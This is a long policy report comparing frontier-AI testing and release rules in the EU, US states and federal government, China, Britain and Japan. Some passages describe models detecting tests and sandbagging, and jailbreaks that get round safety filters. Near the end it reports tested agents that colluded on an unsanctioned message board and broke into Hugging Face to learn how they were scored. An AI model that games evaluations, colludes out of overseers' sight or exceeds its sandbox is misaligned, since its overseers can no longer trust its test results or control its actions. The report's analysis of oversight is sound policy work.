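The argument is strongest for the limits themselves. In risk analysis, where companies must set tolerances and thresholds, the best practices from all 12 frameworks combined would score only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. The argument is much weaker for governance, because a company can appoint a chief risk officer, for example, without any new science. The combined best practices would score 75 per cent on governance, but the median company scored 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

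## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

After the hypothetical developer sets limits in its framework, it has to find out whether the model exceeds them and then decide whether to release it. How far the law controls that decision depends on whether the developer must test the model, whether anyone outside the company must see the results before release, and whether anyone can forbid the release. China comes closest to requiring permission. The EU and South Korea require a report to an authority, California requires publication, and the OECD principles impose no legal duty.

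| Type of duty | Regime | Must the developer test? | Who must see the results, and when? | Can anyone forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior assessment and filing | China, services for the public | Yes, mainly for content | Cyberspace authorities, before launch | In practice, by not accepting the filing |
| Notice to an authority | EU, models with systemic risk | Yes | AI Office, by the day of release or up to 15 business days later | No approval needed, but the Commission can require withdrawal |
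| Notice to an authority | South Korea, systems above the threshold | Must assess risks; the Act names no tests | Science ministry; the Act ties no date to release | No approval needed |
| Publication | California, large frontier developers | As far as their own frameworks provide | The public, in summary, by the day of release | No |
| Publication | New York, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Only for lack of a disclosure statement |
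| No duty | OECD principles | Recommended | Nobody | No |

Illinois copied California's wording on frameworks, so the same answer on testing will apply there once that duty starts in 2028.

### Testing under EU law

Article 55 of the AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, applies to both versions of the invented model. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. The article does not specify which tests to use, a pass mark or a minimum length of testing.

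The Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, lists testing methods that include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps. Signatories must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions can only reveal dangers that someone thought of beforehand.

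The testers need relevant expertise, and the Code's examples include a PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, they can't tell whether a model failed to explain how to make a toxin because it lacked the information or because a filter blocked the answer. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

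Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. The invented developer's model is presumably its most capable so far, so the developer could not use the second exception.

### The Model Report

Before placing the model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes how the company built the model, how people have used it and are likely to use it, and which versions will go on sale. It includes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

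The company must then justify in detail its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must state its safety margin, explain how it decided to go ahead, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The hypothetical developer might argue that its model can guide a novice through some laboratory work but that filters stop 95 per cent of such requests. It would have to add that this argument fails if somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass the filters.

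The report must contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks and describe how the testers ran and scored each evaluation. It also includes at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the company cannot pick its best answers. The AI Office can ask for many more samples. The report compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It attaches outside evaluators' reports where available and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

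The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market, so a company could send it on the day it starts selling the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, which means the detailed test results could arrive about three weeks after the first sale. The company must still send an interim version without delay, containing its justification and any major changes in the wider risk landscape.

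A developer that sells only a finished chatbot still has these duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model normally also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and sells that system.

Under the Code, the company decides whether to release a model. The Commission can evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can do this evaluation before release. But the company does not have to wait for the Commission, so it could submit its report an hour before the first sale, leaving officials only that hour to find a serious problem before the model is sold.

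### The EU steps as a dated checklist

Suppose the invented developer has signed the Code and plans its first sale for Thursday 17 December 2026. Business days in the table exclude weekends, Christmas Day and New Year's Day.

| Date | Step | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2026 | Training begins and the company notifies the Commission | AI Act: within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations |
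| 20 July | The company approves its framework | Code: four weeks after notification |
| 27 July | The AI Office has the unredacted framework | Code: five business days after approval |
| June to September | Staff run lighter tests at set points, such as each doubling of computation | The company chooses the points in its framework |
| 17 September | Training ends and staff start using the model | The company's plan |
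| 21 September to 16 October | The company advertises for outside evaluators | Code's example: a call open for 20 business days |
| 26 October to 20 November | Internal and outside teams run the full evaluations | Code's example: at least 20 business days |
| 23 November to 16 December | The company analyses the results, fixes problems, retests and decides | Code: before release |
| 17 December | The Model Report goes to the AI Office and sales begin | Code: report due by release |
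| 11 January 2027 | The full report is due if the company sent an interim one | Code: 15 business days after release |
| 17 June 2027 | An updated report is due if the model is still among the company's most capable | Code: at least every six months |

The schedule is tightest in the three and a half weeks after the main evaluations. If the company finds on 20 November that the filters fail, and engineers need a week to repair them, another 20 business days of testing would end after Christmas. The company would have to postpone the launch or justify a shorter retest. A shorter retest might be legitimate, because the Code permits the company to reuse earlier work that is still valid, but the company would have to make that judgement while customers were waiting.

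Later changes to the model can require a new assessment. For example, if the company gives the model new tools that undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the tools.

The AI Act requires a form of assessment before the sale of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The provider usually carries out this assessment itself. These duties don't yet apply, and they concern a particular use of a model rather than its general abilities.

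### California's transparency report

The larger version of the invented model would also need a transparency report in California. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lets a developer include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model. Those developers may have little to add.

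The section doesn't require any particular test, so a large frontier developer has to run only the tests it commits to in its own framework. A company that commits to laboratory-style biology tests must carry them out, but if it commits only to having experts discuss the risk, a discussion may be enough.

The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the invented company found that its model could design a new toxin, it could leave out the details. It would have to describe, as far as it safely could, what kind of information it had withheld and why, and it would have to keep the full text for five years.

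The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that ran a sensible test and reported the result honestly would not have broken this rule if the result turned out to be wrong. California therefore gives outsiders some protection against lying but much less against poor testing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 left out parts of an earlier bill, SB 1047, including requirements to disclose testing.

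A substantially modified version of a model needs a new report. The statute leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

### New York's dropped ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further by barring large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the National Law Review, that meant harm on the scale of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or major financial damage.

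The bill text published by the New York State Senate required a developer to describe its testing procedure in detail, including how it assessed whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. The procedure also had to consider whether the model could escape its developer's control or help create another frontier model. These requirements are sensible because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be much more capable with better tools and more time.

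Under the ban, the company would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court. No official would have examined the test results or approved the model before release.

The final law, also on the New York State Senate's site, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's. It drops the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislature still says in its findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the Attorney General cannot enforce a finding. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. The office would probably struggle to restore the ban through a rule, because the act contains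 no standard for release on which to base it.

The one remaining prohibition on deployment applies to developers without a current disclosure statement, regardless of how risky their models are. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section on these statements, also requires a large developer to pay its share of the office's costs. A company that files a statement and pays could release a model it has never tested. Without a statement, it could face a penalty of $1,000 a day even if its tests were excellent.

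### China's assessment before launch

China is the only place compared here where officials examine a general-purpose model before the public can use it. The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing for services that could sway public opinion. The practical details are in TC260-003, a technical document China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that builds on it and took effect in November 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 document.

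1. The provider checks its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample that it should answer.
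4. It sends the assessment, the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and other documents to the provincial cyberspace office. Officials there can question the model themselves before they pass the application to the national Cyberspace Administration.
5. If the national administration accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the provider displays the filing number to its users.

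The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The procedure is formally a filing rather than a licence, but companies normally wait for it to finish before launching publicly, and officials can delay it by asking for changes. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had listed 302 services. A company that only connects its product to a model with a completed filing can usually use a shorter registration procedure.

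The pass marks are easy to check, but a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the main test.

Most of the 31 risks concern what a model writes. They include discrimination, violations of commercial rules, infringements of other people's rights, and content that threatens state power or national unity. The list overlaps somewhat with severe hazards because it includes terrorism and violence. The 2024 document also advises providers to pay attention to whether models might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no separate test or pass mark for those dangers. The invented developer's model could probably meet China's numerical targets while giving a skilled user substantial help with a pathogen.

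### Why a passed test may prove little

If a test finds that a model can help make a weapon, that is good evidence that the danger exists. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose outside testers send 5,000 dangerous biology requests and the invented developer's filters stop all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^5000

This chance is still about 5 per cent when p is 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000. A perfect score therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that about 600 in a million such requests would get through. The calculation holds only if real requests resemble the test requests. But attackers keep rewording a request until one version works, and may then share that wording with others.

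A related problem is that tests of ability may understate what a model can do, because testers give it too little time or the wrong software, or phrase the task badly. More patient users can later find abilities that the testers missed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) draws on the 2026 International AI Safety Report to argue that evaluations in general often fail to predict real-world performance, either because the scores are inflated or because the test conditions differ too much from actual use.

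A model may also be able to tell when it is being tested. The EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists this ability among possible sources of systemic risk. Its definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and then underperforming. If a model behaves better when it detects a test than it does with ordinary users, a good test result is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

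A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of cases when it suspects nothing but in only 0.1 per cent when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 95 per cent of evaluations. The testers would see

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

If the model never classified ordinary use as a test, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about ten times the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

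Even a well-run test requires judgement calls that affect the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI could not tell whether it was able to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If a model answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, got 30 wrong and refused 30, it would score 70 per cent under this method, but 40 per cent if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a model that looks much safer.

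### What the laws say about the quality of tests

The EU Code addresses these problems in the most detail. Evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, serve as a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it, and give consistent results when repeated. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Evaluations must also test the safeguards, including under attack.

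These requirements are demanding, but nobody yet has a dependable way to show how a model behaves outside tests if it nearly always treats its situation as a possible test. The Code requires methods at least as good as the state of the art, and a developer can meet that standard with methods that are still inadequate. The safety margin in the developer's framework is supposed to allow for the resulting error, but the developer has to choose the margin without knowing how large that error is.

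Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves developers too much freedom to decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and which choices to explain. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the choices developers have to make. Every developer would then state what it chose and why, including, for example, how it scored refusals. This would make it easier to compare companies' results and spot unusually lenient methods, though it wouldn't make the tests more accurate.

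California and New York set no standard for how well a developer must test. China's documents are far more precise about sample sizes and pass marks than the EU Code. A pass mark is easier to set for content, because reviewers can read an answer and decide whether the rules allow it. Testing whether a model would help a novice complete months of laboratory work requires a much longer and more expensive experiment, and the result may still be uncertain.

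### The argument over prior approval

Supporters of stronger controls point to harms that nobody can undo. A developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a penalty after a pandemic would not help those who had died. A California State Assembly committee acknowledges in an analysis that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and could even make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI abilities jumped suddenly. A company that has spent heavily on a model also has a financial reason to interpret unclear test results in its own favour. Regulators, rather than manufacturers, make the equivalent decision for medicines and passenger aircraft.

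A legislature can forbid dangerous releases without setting up a licensing office. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and New York's original bill contained a similar ban. Under such a ban, the company would still decide whether to release a model, but it would know that a court might later examine whether the decision was reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favours a duty of this kind because it would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum safety standards.

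A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would instead require developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request for testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment seems to depend on co-operation rather than on the test results, so a developer that complied could apparently still release a model that did badly. Congress has not passed the bill.

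Industry groups argue that developers can't predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association objected that New York's original bill would hold back open-source development and distract companies from the risk work they already do. It expected developers to keep advanced models out of New York rather than make them safer. The prediction argument is weaker than it seems, because a court would be unlikely to call a risk unreasonable if no careful developer could have foreseen it. The threat to withhold models is more serious for a single state than for the United States or the EU, whose markets are much harder to give up.

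The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A regulator would also need enough skilled staff to judge the evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter called for the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people when they published the chapter in July 2025. China's long list of filings shows that a government can process many applications, but its officials mostly check content, which takes less specialised knowledge than judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

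The best argument against requiring approval before release is that the tests are weak. An official who certified a model as safe would be relying on the same uncertain results as the developer, and customers might trust the certificate more than they should. This argument applies mainly to certifying good results. A test that finds a serious danger provides much stronger evidence than one that finds none, so a regulator needs less science to block a release than to certify a model as safe.

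A regulator could use such a power in time only if it saw the results before the sale. US merger law addresses a similar problem by making companies report large deals and then usually wait 30 days, during which the authorities can investigate and go to court. The EU Code has no such waiting period for the Model Report. If it had a 30-day waiting period and the invented developer finished its report on 11 December, the first sale would move from 17 December to 10 January, about three and a half weeks later.

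## Testing by governments where no law requires it

The US federal government, the United Kingdom and Japan all adhere to the OECD Recommendation, but none of them has a statute that requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. Japan's general AI law imposes no fines. Developers voluntarily let American and British officials test many models before release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export law, which it had never before applied to AI in this way.

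### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at tasks such as hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

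The other is a voluntary framework, designed with developers. A developer can ask the government whether the framework covers a model still under development. If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

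The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That can be much earlier than the public release date, which news reports often use instead. Suppose the invented developer starts public sales on 17 December but lets three banks try the model as trusted partners from 1 December. Officials could then have the model from 1 November, when the main evaluations have been running for less than a week. Counting back from public release would give 17 November.

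The order does not use training computation as a criterion, so the company's two versions would face the same test. Because the threshold is secret, the company would have to ask whether its model is covered.

A developer breaks no rule if it does not ask to take part, because Section 3(c) of President Trump's AI executive order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft provided for a longer period of access, 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

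The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not plan to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and other developers had to guess what it contained. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

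In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. There is good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them, but publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal nothing about the questions.

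### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

A small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested models by agreement since before the order. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By late October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

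On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover evaluation before and after release, along with joint research. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

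A commercial laboratory would struggle to match that last part, because few of its staff are allowed to see classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. But NIST lists the purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements and keeping the government informed. The announcement includes no pass mark and no power to delay a release.

The centre also develops tests with companies. In October Scale AI, which builds evaluations, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high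 risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even after recognising that a question might have a harmful use. A developer could respond immediately by retraining its model to weigh the risk. The order's classified tests would miss this problem because they measure only cyber abilities.

The public now learns less from the centre than it did. The administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. ARY News reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the web page announcing the May agreements disappeared within a week. The government gave no immediate explanation.

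By November the centre had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope closer ties to the president will bring it more money. Outsiders are unlikely to know which is happening while the findings stay private.

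### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after the president signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Because US export law can treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

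Anthropic received the letter on the afternoon of 12 June and disabled both models for all customers because it could not separate users by nationality at short notice. The government did not publish the letter at the time, but there is no real doubt that it was sent. Anthropic described it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On 18 June a congressman wrote to Lutnick that the licence requirement raised important questions for the wider US AI industry (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A senior Commerce official later answered questions about it in Congress.

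The Commerce Department regularly uses private letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for certain sales, usually to particular buyers of products such as chip-making equipment. Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

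According to Mayer Brown, the letter was new in both what it controlled and how far it reached. The department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The rule behind the letter concerns the intelligence services of a few countries, which makes it an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadian office workers. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department later withdrew the controls, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

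The letter contradicted the executive order less clearly than it might seem. Section 3(c) prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into that section, but it leaves in place the powers agencies already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

It is harder to judge whether the restriction was justified. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government did not publish evidence of anything worse. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported.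 When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic worked with the US government on attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent a restriction days after release. A cautious company considering voluntary tests might conclude that handing over a model early mainly gives officials material to use against it, or that officials who know a model well are less likely to panic over a single jailbreak. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether companies can see the rules in advance.

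On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence but reserved the right to adjust the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick said in his statement that the controls in the 12 June letter "are withdrawn" and that a licence is no longer required, although S&P Global described this as a partial reversal.

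### How voluntary the arrangement is

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 returned to some users, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. No published rule required this, but OpenAI had just seen access to Anthropic's model restricted. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the order.

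Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argues that the scheme has become an approval system in practice, and that nobody knows what a company must do to pass. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises the argument. Ball would prefer the government to certify independent auditors, who would check each company against its own safety framework. The events of June support his first claim well, because a request from an agency that has just shut down a rival's product is hard to refuse. They are weaker evidence of a lasting approval system, since both episodes fell in the same month, before the framework existed, and most of what officials have asked of developers since August is secret.

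If the hypothetical developer hosts its model in the United States, it may face the same risk. If it received a letter like the one Anthropic received the day after launch, it would have to stop sales in the EU and South Korea until it obtained a licence. It could keep serving Americans in California only if it could identify which users there were American.

On 29 September, President Trump also signed a purely voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open whether these steps should later become law, and by November the administration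 had not said how it would monitor them.

### Proposals in Congress

When the administration was still considering a review system, Lawfare doubted that the president had legal authority to impose one. Congress would therefore probably have to create any general duty to submit models for testing. The FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act are among the proposals to make testing mandatory or override state laws. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and neither had the September Senate draft on blocking unsafe models or the 2025 bill for testing by the Department of Energy.

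The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, released around the same time as the executive order, that would create a federal framework and override some state AI laws for a limited time. Separately, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

The effect of such an override on a developer depends on what replaces the state duties. If Congress overrode California's law and left federal testing voluntary, the invented company's larger model would no longer need a public transparency report, and no official would have to examine it. If Congress also made testing compulsory, the company would have to submit the model for federal testing instead of publishing a report, and the test results might stay secret.

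Mandatory testing can also be weaker than it sounds. One proposed framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In its comments on the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of such a rule is limited by CAISI's capacity. If five companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only two, the other three models could legally be released untested. The institute also suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

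### The British institute and the Manchester Compact

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology ministry, has tested frontier models since the government founded it in November 2023. It too works by agreement. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that companies including Google DeepMind already gave the institute recent leading models before deployment. He added that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

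Pressure for a law grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside systems during security tests. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. In December, ministers still opposed mandatory testing, and Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

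The practical case for that order is that a British testing law would mostly concern models built elsewhere, and developers could respond by releasing them later in Britain. But Britain's institute is already among the best funded of its kind, so the country is better placed than most to run a compulsory scheme. Waiting for an agreement also leaves the institute dependent on developers' goodwill during the talks.

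Burnham's principles are intended for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Because China belongs to the G20, the compact could extend China's commitments on human oversight beyond the 2019 G20 principles. However, G20 agreements are not normally legally binding, and the United States would have to accept independent checks that its federal law does not require.

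### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The Act set up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan.

Under Article 7, companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business must try to use the technology to work more efficiently and create new industries. They must also co-operate with government measures. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. It can't use the Act to fine a company that ignores the advice or to stop a model's release. The Act also doesn't require developers to test models, write a safety framework or send officials a report.

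The government deliberately left out fines. It thought Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, and feared that heavy regulation would widen the gap. An expert group had advised it to rely on existing laws and voluntary efforts, and to add new duties only where these were not enough. Japanese law on matters such as privacy, copyright and fraud still applies to AI, with its own penalties. This works reasonably well for harms that those laws already describe, but does much less about a model that could help someone build a weapon and has not yet done so, because nobody has broken an existing law yet.

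If the hypothetical developer added Japan to its markets, the Act would require almost nothing of it before launch. Officials could ask about its tests, and the duty to co-operate would make it awkward to refuse outright, but the company would set its own release date.

### Access by consent and Europe's search for Mythos

Agreements have advantages over statutes. The US centre completed more than 40 evaluations without waiting for Congress to legislate, while the Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than two years after the Act was adopted. Testers and developers can also revise an agreement as models change. A developer may be more open about a fault, and fix it faster, if it does not expect to be fined.

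Government testers who depend on a developer's consent have no right of access, so a reckless company can refuse to be tested. Developers can also limit access after a critical report, which gives testers a reason to publish cautiously. Testers cannot stop a release either. When American officials decided they had to restrict Fable 5, they used export law, which led to a worldwide shutdown over a concern about one type of misuse.

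Europe's attempts to examine Mythos show that access can depend on decisions made elsewhere. By 13 May 2026, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The table compares that request with the decisions that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position of European testers |
|---|---|---|
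| 13 May | European governments are reported to be seeking access | They need the developer's consent |
| 12 June | US licence requirement for all foreign nationals | Anthropic could not lawfully give them Mythos 5 without a US licence |
| 26 June | Exemption for approved partners | Anthropic announces access for US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Anthropic may give access but need not |
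| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | The Commission can demand access to models covered by the AI Act |
| 4 August | US officials brief companies on the voluntary framework | Unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners |

In May, even the EU had to ask for access, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. Those duties also depend largely on a model being placed on the EU market. If a developer offers a model only to selected partners in another country, European officials may have no legal right to see it, even if it could seriously damage European computer systems.

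Britain had fewer powers but more success. Its institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, probably because it had experienced testers and an existing relationship with Anthropic. But the American letter did not exempt British officials, so an agreement between the British government and Anthropic could not have preserved their access.

The Commission's new powers would not guarantee access either if the US government again barred foreigners, as it did in June. If the Commission demanded access anyway, the developer could not obey both. Unless the two had already agreed on access for official testers, a company with its staff and servers in the United States would probably obey the US government first.

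## Models used inside the company before release

A developer can use a model internally months before customers can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and METR reported in May 2026 that the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, cites both figures. A company may use such a model to write code, review security or help train its successor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also counts staff use of a released model as internal use when staff have wider access or weaker safety filters than customers.

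Many legal duties begin only at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this to product law, which is based on the assumption that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the harm comes from customers using it. A model with internet access is much more able to hurt people outside the building during development than a product like a toaster.

The OECD principles don't have this gap, because clause 1.4(a) calls for safety throughout an AI system's lifecycle, which includes testing. The clause therefore applied to the incidents below while they were happening, but it gave nobody the power to act on them.

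### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

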